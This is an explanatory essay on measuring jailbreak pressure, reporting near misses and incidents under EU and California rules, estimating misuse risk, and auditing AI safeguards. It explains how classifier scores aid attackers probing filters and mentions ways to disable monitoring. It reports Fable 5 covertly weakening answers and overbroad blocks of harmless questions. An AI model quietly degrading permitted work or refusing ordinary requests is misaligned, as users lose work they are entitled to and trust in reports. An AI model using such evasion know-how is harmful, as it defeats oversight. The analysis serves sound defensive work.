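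After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a severity scale for jailbreaks that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale adds up the four scores mentioned earlier: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The total determines the level, which can be 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

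A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is used. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw. By this standard, the Amazon bypass would probably have rated 0 or 1, since weaker models could do the same things. But Anthropic wrote the standard after the government had suspended its model, so the company is not a neutral judge of that dispute.

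The scale grades a weakness in the safeguards, whereas pressure measures how hard people are trying to exploit it. A jailbreak that anyone can find online gets the full discoverability score even if nobody has used it. Discoverability and ease of weaponisation help predict how many people could use the technique, but only traffic shows how many are trying. Actual use does figure in Anthropic's example of the most severe class, a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks.

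To see why a response needs both, suppose each successful use of a minor jailbreak causes 1 unit of harm, each successful use of a serious one causes 1,000, and half of all attempts succeed. The table gives the expected harm per day.

| | 10 attempts a day | 10,000 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hole | 5 units: fix it in the next routine update | 5,000 units: fix the filter now, because there are too many accounts to review |
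| Serious hole | 5,000 units: review the few accounts today and fix the filter | 5 million units: switch off the capability until the filter works |

A provider that ranked holes only by severity would leave both minor ones until last, and one that ranked them only by attempts would put off fixing the serious hole that few people have found. The two middle cases cause equal harm today but need different responses. The serious hole is more urgent than its 5,000 units suggest, because one public post could move it into the worst box overnight.

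### Near misses in aviation and AI

A provider with few successful attacks to study can learn from attacks that almost worked. Aviation has learned from near misses for decades. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people on board died. A United crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but United had warned only its own pilots.

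The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response to that crash. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. The regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations they report promptly.

AI companies could benefit from something similar. If one company's output classifier catches a jailbreak that got past its input filter, a competitor without an output classifier would want to know. A neutral body that removed customers' details might also make companies more willing to admit weaknesses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and suggests that incident information can help people prevent repeat incidents, notice new risks, evaluate safeguards and price insurance.

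Unlike pilots, though, attackers are trying to cause the failure, and a detailed account of a near miss may help them avoid the step that failed in the earlier attack. The details would therefore have to stay within a smaller group than in aviation. An amnesty makes sense for a company that admits to a weak filter, but much less for the person who was attacking it.

Counts of near misses are also much less reliable than individual accounts, because they depend on how hard people look. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic launched a programme to collect possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws. If reports then tripled, the model might have become more vulnerable, or more researchers might have started looking. Automatic logging doesn't depend on people choosing to report, but the count still depends on what the detector can detect.

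Companies can also manipulate the count. A company can report fewer near misses by narrowing its definition from blocked requests that scored 0.90–0.95 to ones that scored 0.90–0.91, or look vigilant by widening the band to include thousands of homework questions. A count of the safeguards that each attack beat would be harder to manipulate, though a company could still add a trivial extra check to make every attack look further from success.

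Providers can correct for changes in detection by planting known attacks in their traffic. Suppose a provider plants 100 attacks every month and detects 60 in the spring but 90 in the autumn. Its count of near misses could then rise by 50% without any increase in real attacks. Publishing the detection rate alongside that count would make the trend easier to interpret and cheating easier to spot, provided the provider doesn't choose planted attacks that it knows it can catch.

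### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must send regulators an initial report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for deaths. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

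These deadlines depend on harm or an actual breach, so a heavy but unsuccessful attack doesn't trigger them. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a serious incident occurs later, the company's report must include any connected patterns it has detected, which may include data on near misses.

Near misses can also matter when no serious incident follows. Under the code, whose text the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a company must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code lists near misses among its examples of such reasons. Five attempts that beat every safeguard except the last might undermine the company's case, while forty thousand blocked attempts that never came close would, if anything, support it. A company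 that logs only verdicts can't tell these situations apart, so it may not know that it has something to report.

The code's preamble also says companies should keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice an incident. It doesn't require them to store classifier scores, but it lists privacy-preserving logging as an example of a monitoring method.

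California's SB 53 covers less. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. These cover injuries or deaths that result from tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or from losing control of a model. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The only incident that requires no physical harm or damage is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That concerns the model's behaviour and not a user's, so companies don't have to report failed jailbreaks, however many there are.

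The public will learn little from these reports. People can't obtain them through records requests, and even the versions legislators receive may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state will publish a summary, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes as annual and anonymised.

### Estimating the risk that remains

A provider also has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to keep a model on the market. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate risk from the effort needed to get past its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

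The developer first pays red-teamers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many they obtain after each hour of work. Instead of banning their accounts during this test, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their recorded time the time a separate team needed to get around a ban. The resulting curve relates the time an attacker spends evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

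The developer then estimates how much risk the protected model adds. If $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year to cause a disaster, $D$ is the average damage if one succeeds, $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to work, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, the added risk is

$$U=aD\int_0^\infty\bigl(p_{\text{with AI}}(t)-p_{\text{without AI}}(t)\bigr)f(t)\,dt$$

Safeguards reduce risk by delaying attackers. Suppose an attacker needs 100 dangerous answers and can use five a day. With an unprotected model, they would finish in 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days in total, they would finish in 80. If half of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who finish by 90%.

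Traffic from the real service could improve some of these estimates. How long people keep trying after a block is evidence about $f(t)$, and the number of tries per success shows whether real attackers find the safeguards as hard to get past as the red-teamers did. The time to detection is part of the delay before the developer can respond. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues also watches the black market and buys jailbreaks when their price falls to what an amateur might pay. A falling price would be a useful warning in a month when blocks also fell.

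The estimate has to stay current, because a universal jailbreak can remove most of the delay at once. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after such a jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted well before that point. The researchers chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, and warn that it would be too slow if someone could cause a disaster within days.

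The number of attempts and the damage per success are probably the weakest inputs. An attempt means an amateur spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so a million blocked requests might contain none. Careful attackers may never trigger a block, and people who stop after a ban may have moved to another service. The damage estimate rests almost entirely on expert judgement. If experts disagree tenfold about each of these two inputs, the final estimate can vary a hundredfold, even if the red-teamers measured the safeguards perfectly. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

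Relative changes in risk are easier to estimate because $a$ and $D$ multiply the whole result. If both stay the same while a new jailbreak halves the time needed to evade the safeguards, the developer can calculate how many times larger the risk has become without knowing either number. Pressure data are therefore more useful for detecting changes in a service's risk than for estimating its absolute level.

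## Who should see the signal

A provider can keep a pressure signal inside the company and still use it to repair filters, choose cases for review and notice new attacks. But others have good reasons to want it. Someone whose request is blocked wants to know why, a developer wants to know which of its customers is causing trouble, and the public wants evidence that the safeguards work.

| Who sees the signal | What they could do with it | What harm it could cause |
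|---|---|---|
| The person making the request | Correct a misunderstanding, appeal or stop | It could help an attacker improve the next attempt |
| The developer whose product sends the request | Find and stop one bad user | A dishonest developer could learn from it, and an honest one could punish an innocent user |
| The provider's own staff | Rank cases, repair filters and investigate incidents | Employees could snoop or leak it |
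| Outside auditors and governments | Check the provider's claims | It could expose private conversations or become a list of suspects |
| Other AI companies | Block the same technique | One company's mistakes could spread, or the recipient could be the attacker |

### What a failed attempt reveals

Looking for a gap in a filter goes faster when each failed attempt shows how close it came. The same is true of opening a combination lock, though that search is much more orderly. If a lock has four dials with ten digits each, someone who learns only whether it opens may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, they need at most 40 tries.

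A plain yes or no reveals something too, though usually less. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a share $p$ of attempts gets through, each verdict carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If one attempt in 1,000 gets through, a pass-or-fail result gives the attacker only about 0.011 bits of information per attempt, because the attacker could already guess that it would fail. A score with 100 possible values can carry up to 6.6 bits, nearly 600 times as much. The real difference is smaller, since similar requests tend to get similar scores and much of the information is useless to an attacker.

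OpenAI's outside testers, who could see live classifier labels for GPT-5.6, probed it more systematically. Anthropic made a related argument in a June 2026 statement about Claude Fable 5: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Neither example shows how much an attacker gains from scores alone.

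This is a strong reason to hide scores from the people making requests, but providers can still record them. An attacker who can't read an internal log learns nothing from it unless the provider acts on it in a way the attacker can notice, such as delaying an answer. The provider can make such actions less informative by basing them on an account's total over several days rather than on the latest score, so that the attacker can't link a change in the service to a particular attempt.

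The log still needs protection inside the company. It lists the attacks that came closest to working, so a leak could do more damage than showing one person a single score. Engineers who repair filters need the text and scores but rarely the names. Reviewers need the account's history, and sales staff don't need any of this information. The provider can also record who opens each file, making it easier to catch an employee who looks up a neighbour.

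### Fable 5's hidden restrictions

A provider can keep its scores private and still be open about what it does with them. Anthropic was not fully open about this when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 openly passed suspicious requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. But if someone asked for help developing frontier AI models, Anthropic could weaken Fable 5's own answer without telling them.

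Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, but users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". They would work by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or making small adjustments to the model. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 still confirms that the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it was running.

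Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. It said the restrictions targeted narrow tasks, such as building infrastructure to train large models, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 weakened answers.

Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Lambert asked on Interconnects why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier that openly downgraded these requests, as it did for biology. The inconsistency made him suspect that Anthropic was protecting its market position.

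Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would now visibly switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrow because attackers can't easily test its limits, whereas a visible one has to be broader and so interrupts more harmless users. The visible safeguards were broad. The day after launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. But Anthropic also says it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, so visibility may not have been the main reason the safeguards were broad.

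Secrecy also makes a low false positive rate hard to check. The writer noticed the protein mistake because the service announced the switch, and by the time the article came out, the service was answering the question normally. A researcher given a quietly weakened answer about training a model would probably have blamed the model or the question. They wouldn't have known to report the mistake, so Anthropic's count of complaints would have missed it.

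Hidden weakening would also have distorted independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how even visible switching complicated tests of Fable 5, partly because Claude Code recorded the switch separately from the answer. *Fallbacks*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the institute's testing software now records which model produced each answer, so testers can separate Fable 5's results from Opus's. Under the original policy, the record would have listed Fable 5 for every answer.

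### What people see now

People who use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps now see a notice when the model changes and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also explains how to turn off automatic switching and report a mistaken block. Users learn which subjects can cause a switch, but not how suspicious their request looked.

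A single block probably needs less explanation than an account restriction. If a provider restricts an account because of accumulated pressure, it should tell the user the general subject, the end date and how to appeal. A toxicologist who is told "Extra checks until March 14 because of repeated requests about toxins" can explain why they made those requests. Giving a score, such as "Pressure score 8.7 out of 10", would mainly help someone who wants to stay below 10.

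Sometimes a person also needs to know where the problem came from. Anthropic warns that its checks cover files, search results and material from connected services, so something the person didn't write can trigger a block. A provider could name the file without identifying the sentence. The victim of hidden instructions would then know what to remove, while an attacker would learn less about which words triggered the classifier.

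### Developers as partners and suspects

Developers are the hardest group to decide about. On the tutoring app described earlier, the developer may be the only one who can identify the user asking about toxins, talk to them and close their account. But the developer could also be a criminal group with its own software, and then every detail the provider sends would go to the attacker. The same is true if someone steals an honest developer's key.

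Current services reveal some information about blocks and restrictions. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a developer whose request is refused usually receives a policy category, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", and a short explanation. The documented fields do not include a score.

OpenAI returns the error code "cyber_policy" when it has suspended access over suspicious cybersecurity activity. For customers whose data it doesn't retain, the same code can also mean it has rejected a single request. An honest developer would want to know which happened, because it may be right to ignore one rejection, while a suspension needs immediate attention.

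OpenAI also returns an error when a developer sends a request with the safety identifier of an end user OpenAI has blocked. Developers can route warnings and deactivation notices about particular users to their own investigation or support teams. Such a warning can be more useful than a score because it identifies the account that needs attention, and it gives an attacker little information about any one attempt.

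Microsoft goes further and offers its Azure customers a graded abuse score for each user. A provider that wants to share grades can make them coarser, delay them or combine several attempts into one report. The table applies these options to forty attempts in a week, like those of account B. It shows the most information each report could carry. The developer would see any report in addition to the verdicts, which they see anyway.

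| Report to the developer | Most information in a week | When an honest developer can act |
|---|---|---|
| A score with 100 values after each attempt | 266 bits | At once |
| One of four bands after each attempt | 80 bits | At once |
| One of four bands per user each day | 14 bits | The next day |
| One of four bands per user each week | 2 bits | The next week |
| A weekly total for the whole product | Depends on the size of the total | The next week, without knowing which user to look for |

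Delaying and aggregating reports helps more than only making them coarser, because an attacker who gets a band after every attempt can still see which changes helped. A daily band for each user seems a reasonable compromise for developers whose identity and business the provider has checked. The provider still has to restrict dangerous users itself, since an attacker may succeed long before the report arrives. Developers it hasn't checked can instead get the error, the category and a notice of any restriction. A dishonest developer can invent end users to get more reports, so opening a new account should not be enough to receive bands for each user.

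An honest developer can also harm users. The developer may be the user's employer or school, and an employee could lose a job over a "high" band caused by a faulty filter or by work on a novel. The provider should therefore send the general subject and the dates with the band, and require the developer to hear the user's explanation before imposing a lasting penalty.

A provider can make each attempt more expensive instead of revealing less. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing, "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic’s safeguards at scale". At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost about $4. That would hardly deter one determined person, but the charges add up for automated attacks with very long prompts.

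Anthropic charges for refusals only in the categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity. This is fairer than charging for every refusal, but what customers pay then depends on a false positive rate that Anthropic measures itself. That is a good reason for someone else to check the rate.

### Auditors and governments

Outside auditors can examine evidence that would help attackers if it were public. In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' own misbehaviour posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from its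 public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That monitoring covers Anthropic's AI agents, not its customers, but figures on attacks could mislead the public in the same way. A company could truthfully publish a high detection rate and leave out the three attacks that best showed its weaknesses.

According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but leaves out the specifics to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. Otherwise, a future model could learn from the report how to avoid the monitor.

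An auditor also learns more by testing a system than by reading about it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Earlier in the year, according to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. To test a pressure signal, an auditor could plant attacks and choose for itself which dismissed cases to read. It could do most of this without seeing customers' names.

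The public then has to trust the auditor, so the auditor's contract matters. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. It made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. But if a company used such a veto against an unfavourable review, the public might never know the review existed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on terms that served readers better. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. A similar arrangement would suit an audit of safeguards. The auditor could report that a filter missed 40% of planted attacks and keep the attacks secret.

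More companies may soon have auditors. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

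The accord sets no date for finishing the audits. The companies have until January 31 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. If each company writes its own standard, passing will mean something different at each. None of the dated commitments Stan lists requires figures on attempted attacks, though an auditor could ask for them.

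Governments need a stricter limit than auditors because they can arrest people. If a ministry could search for everyone with a high pressure score, most of the suspects it found would be innocent, and some governments would use the search mainly to find dissidents. Totals and audit results are enough to oversee a company. A government should have to go through the usual legal process to get a named person's records, except in emergencies and for incident reports that the law already requires.

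### Other AI companies

A person banned by one provider can open an account with another the same afternoon, so companies could catch more attackers by sharing what they know. Attack techniques are the safest thing to share, because a company can test its filter against a new way of disguising harmful requests without learning anything about another company's customers.

Sharing people's scores is much riskier. Suppose five companies each independently and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless users, and each restricts anyone flagged by any of the five. About 2.5% of harmless people who use all five would lose access to all of them. If the companies' filters make similar mistakes, fewer people are affected, but several companies may wrongly flag the same toxicologist and appear to confirm one another's error.

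The recipient of the signal may also be a suspect. For example, a detailed report on how Anthropic detected the AI companies that were copying Claude would have helped those companies most. Lambert argues on Interconnects that companies and public researchers should share information and build safeguards together. They can do this for many weaknesses, but a neutral body, like the one suggested for near misses, would have to decide who receives the details.

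### What published figures would reward

Suppose companies A and B each face 1,000 attacks a month, and A detects 900 while B detects 300. If both publish only the number of attacks they detected, A looks three times as dangerous as B. If customers or regulators react to that number, A could improve its reputation by making its detector worse, and B would have no reason to improve its own.

Reversing the reward doesn't solve the problem. If people treat a high number of blocks as a sign of vigilance, a company can impress them by blocking harmless requests. Fable 5's broad filters at launch would have looked excellent by this measure, and blocking the protein question would have counted in their favor.

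Most figures in a pressure signal can't be compared between companies. Blocks per million requests depend on the threshold and on the customers, since a service for security professionals gets more suspicious requests than one for cooks. Average scores depend on the classifier. The number of banned accounts partly depends on how easily people can open new ones, and the share of appeals that succeed depends on who decides them. A company can still use these figures to follow its own trend if it keeps its definitions the same.

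The most comparable figure would be the share of planted attacks each company detects, if the same auditor sends the same attacks to all of them. In the example, A would detect about 90% and B about 30%, so A would get the reward. The auditor also has to send both companies the same harmless requests, because a company that flags everything would detect 100% of the attacks. The auditor should keep the test secret and replace it regularly, or companies will train their filters to recognise it.

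Even a fair test needs to be large. With 100 planted attacks per company, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a company at 90% may be no better than one at 85%. An auditor would need about 700 attacks per company to have a good chance of confirming a difference that small. The auditor should also publish separate results for biology, cybersecurity and other subjects, since a company could otherwise raise its average with attacks that are easy to catch.
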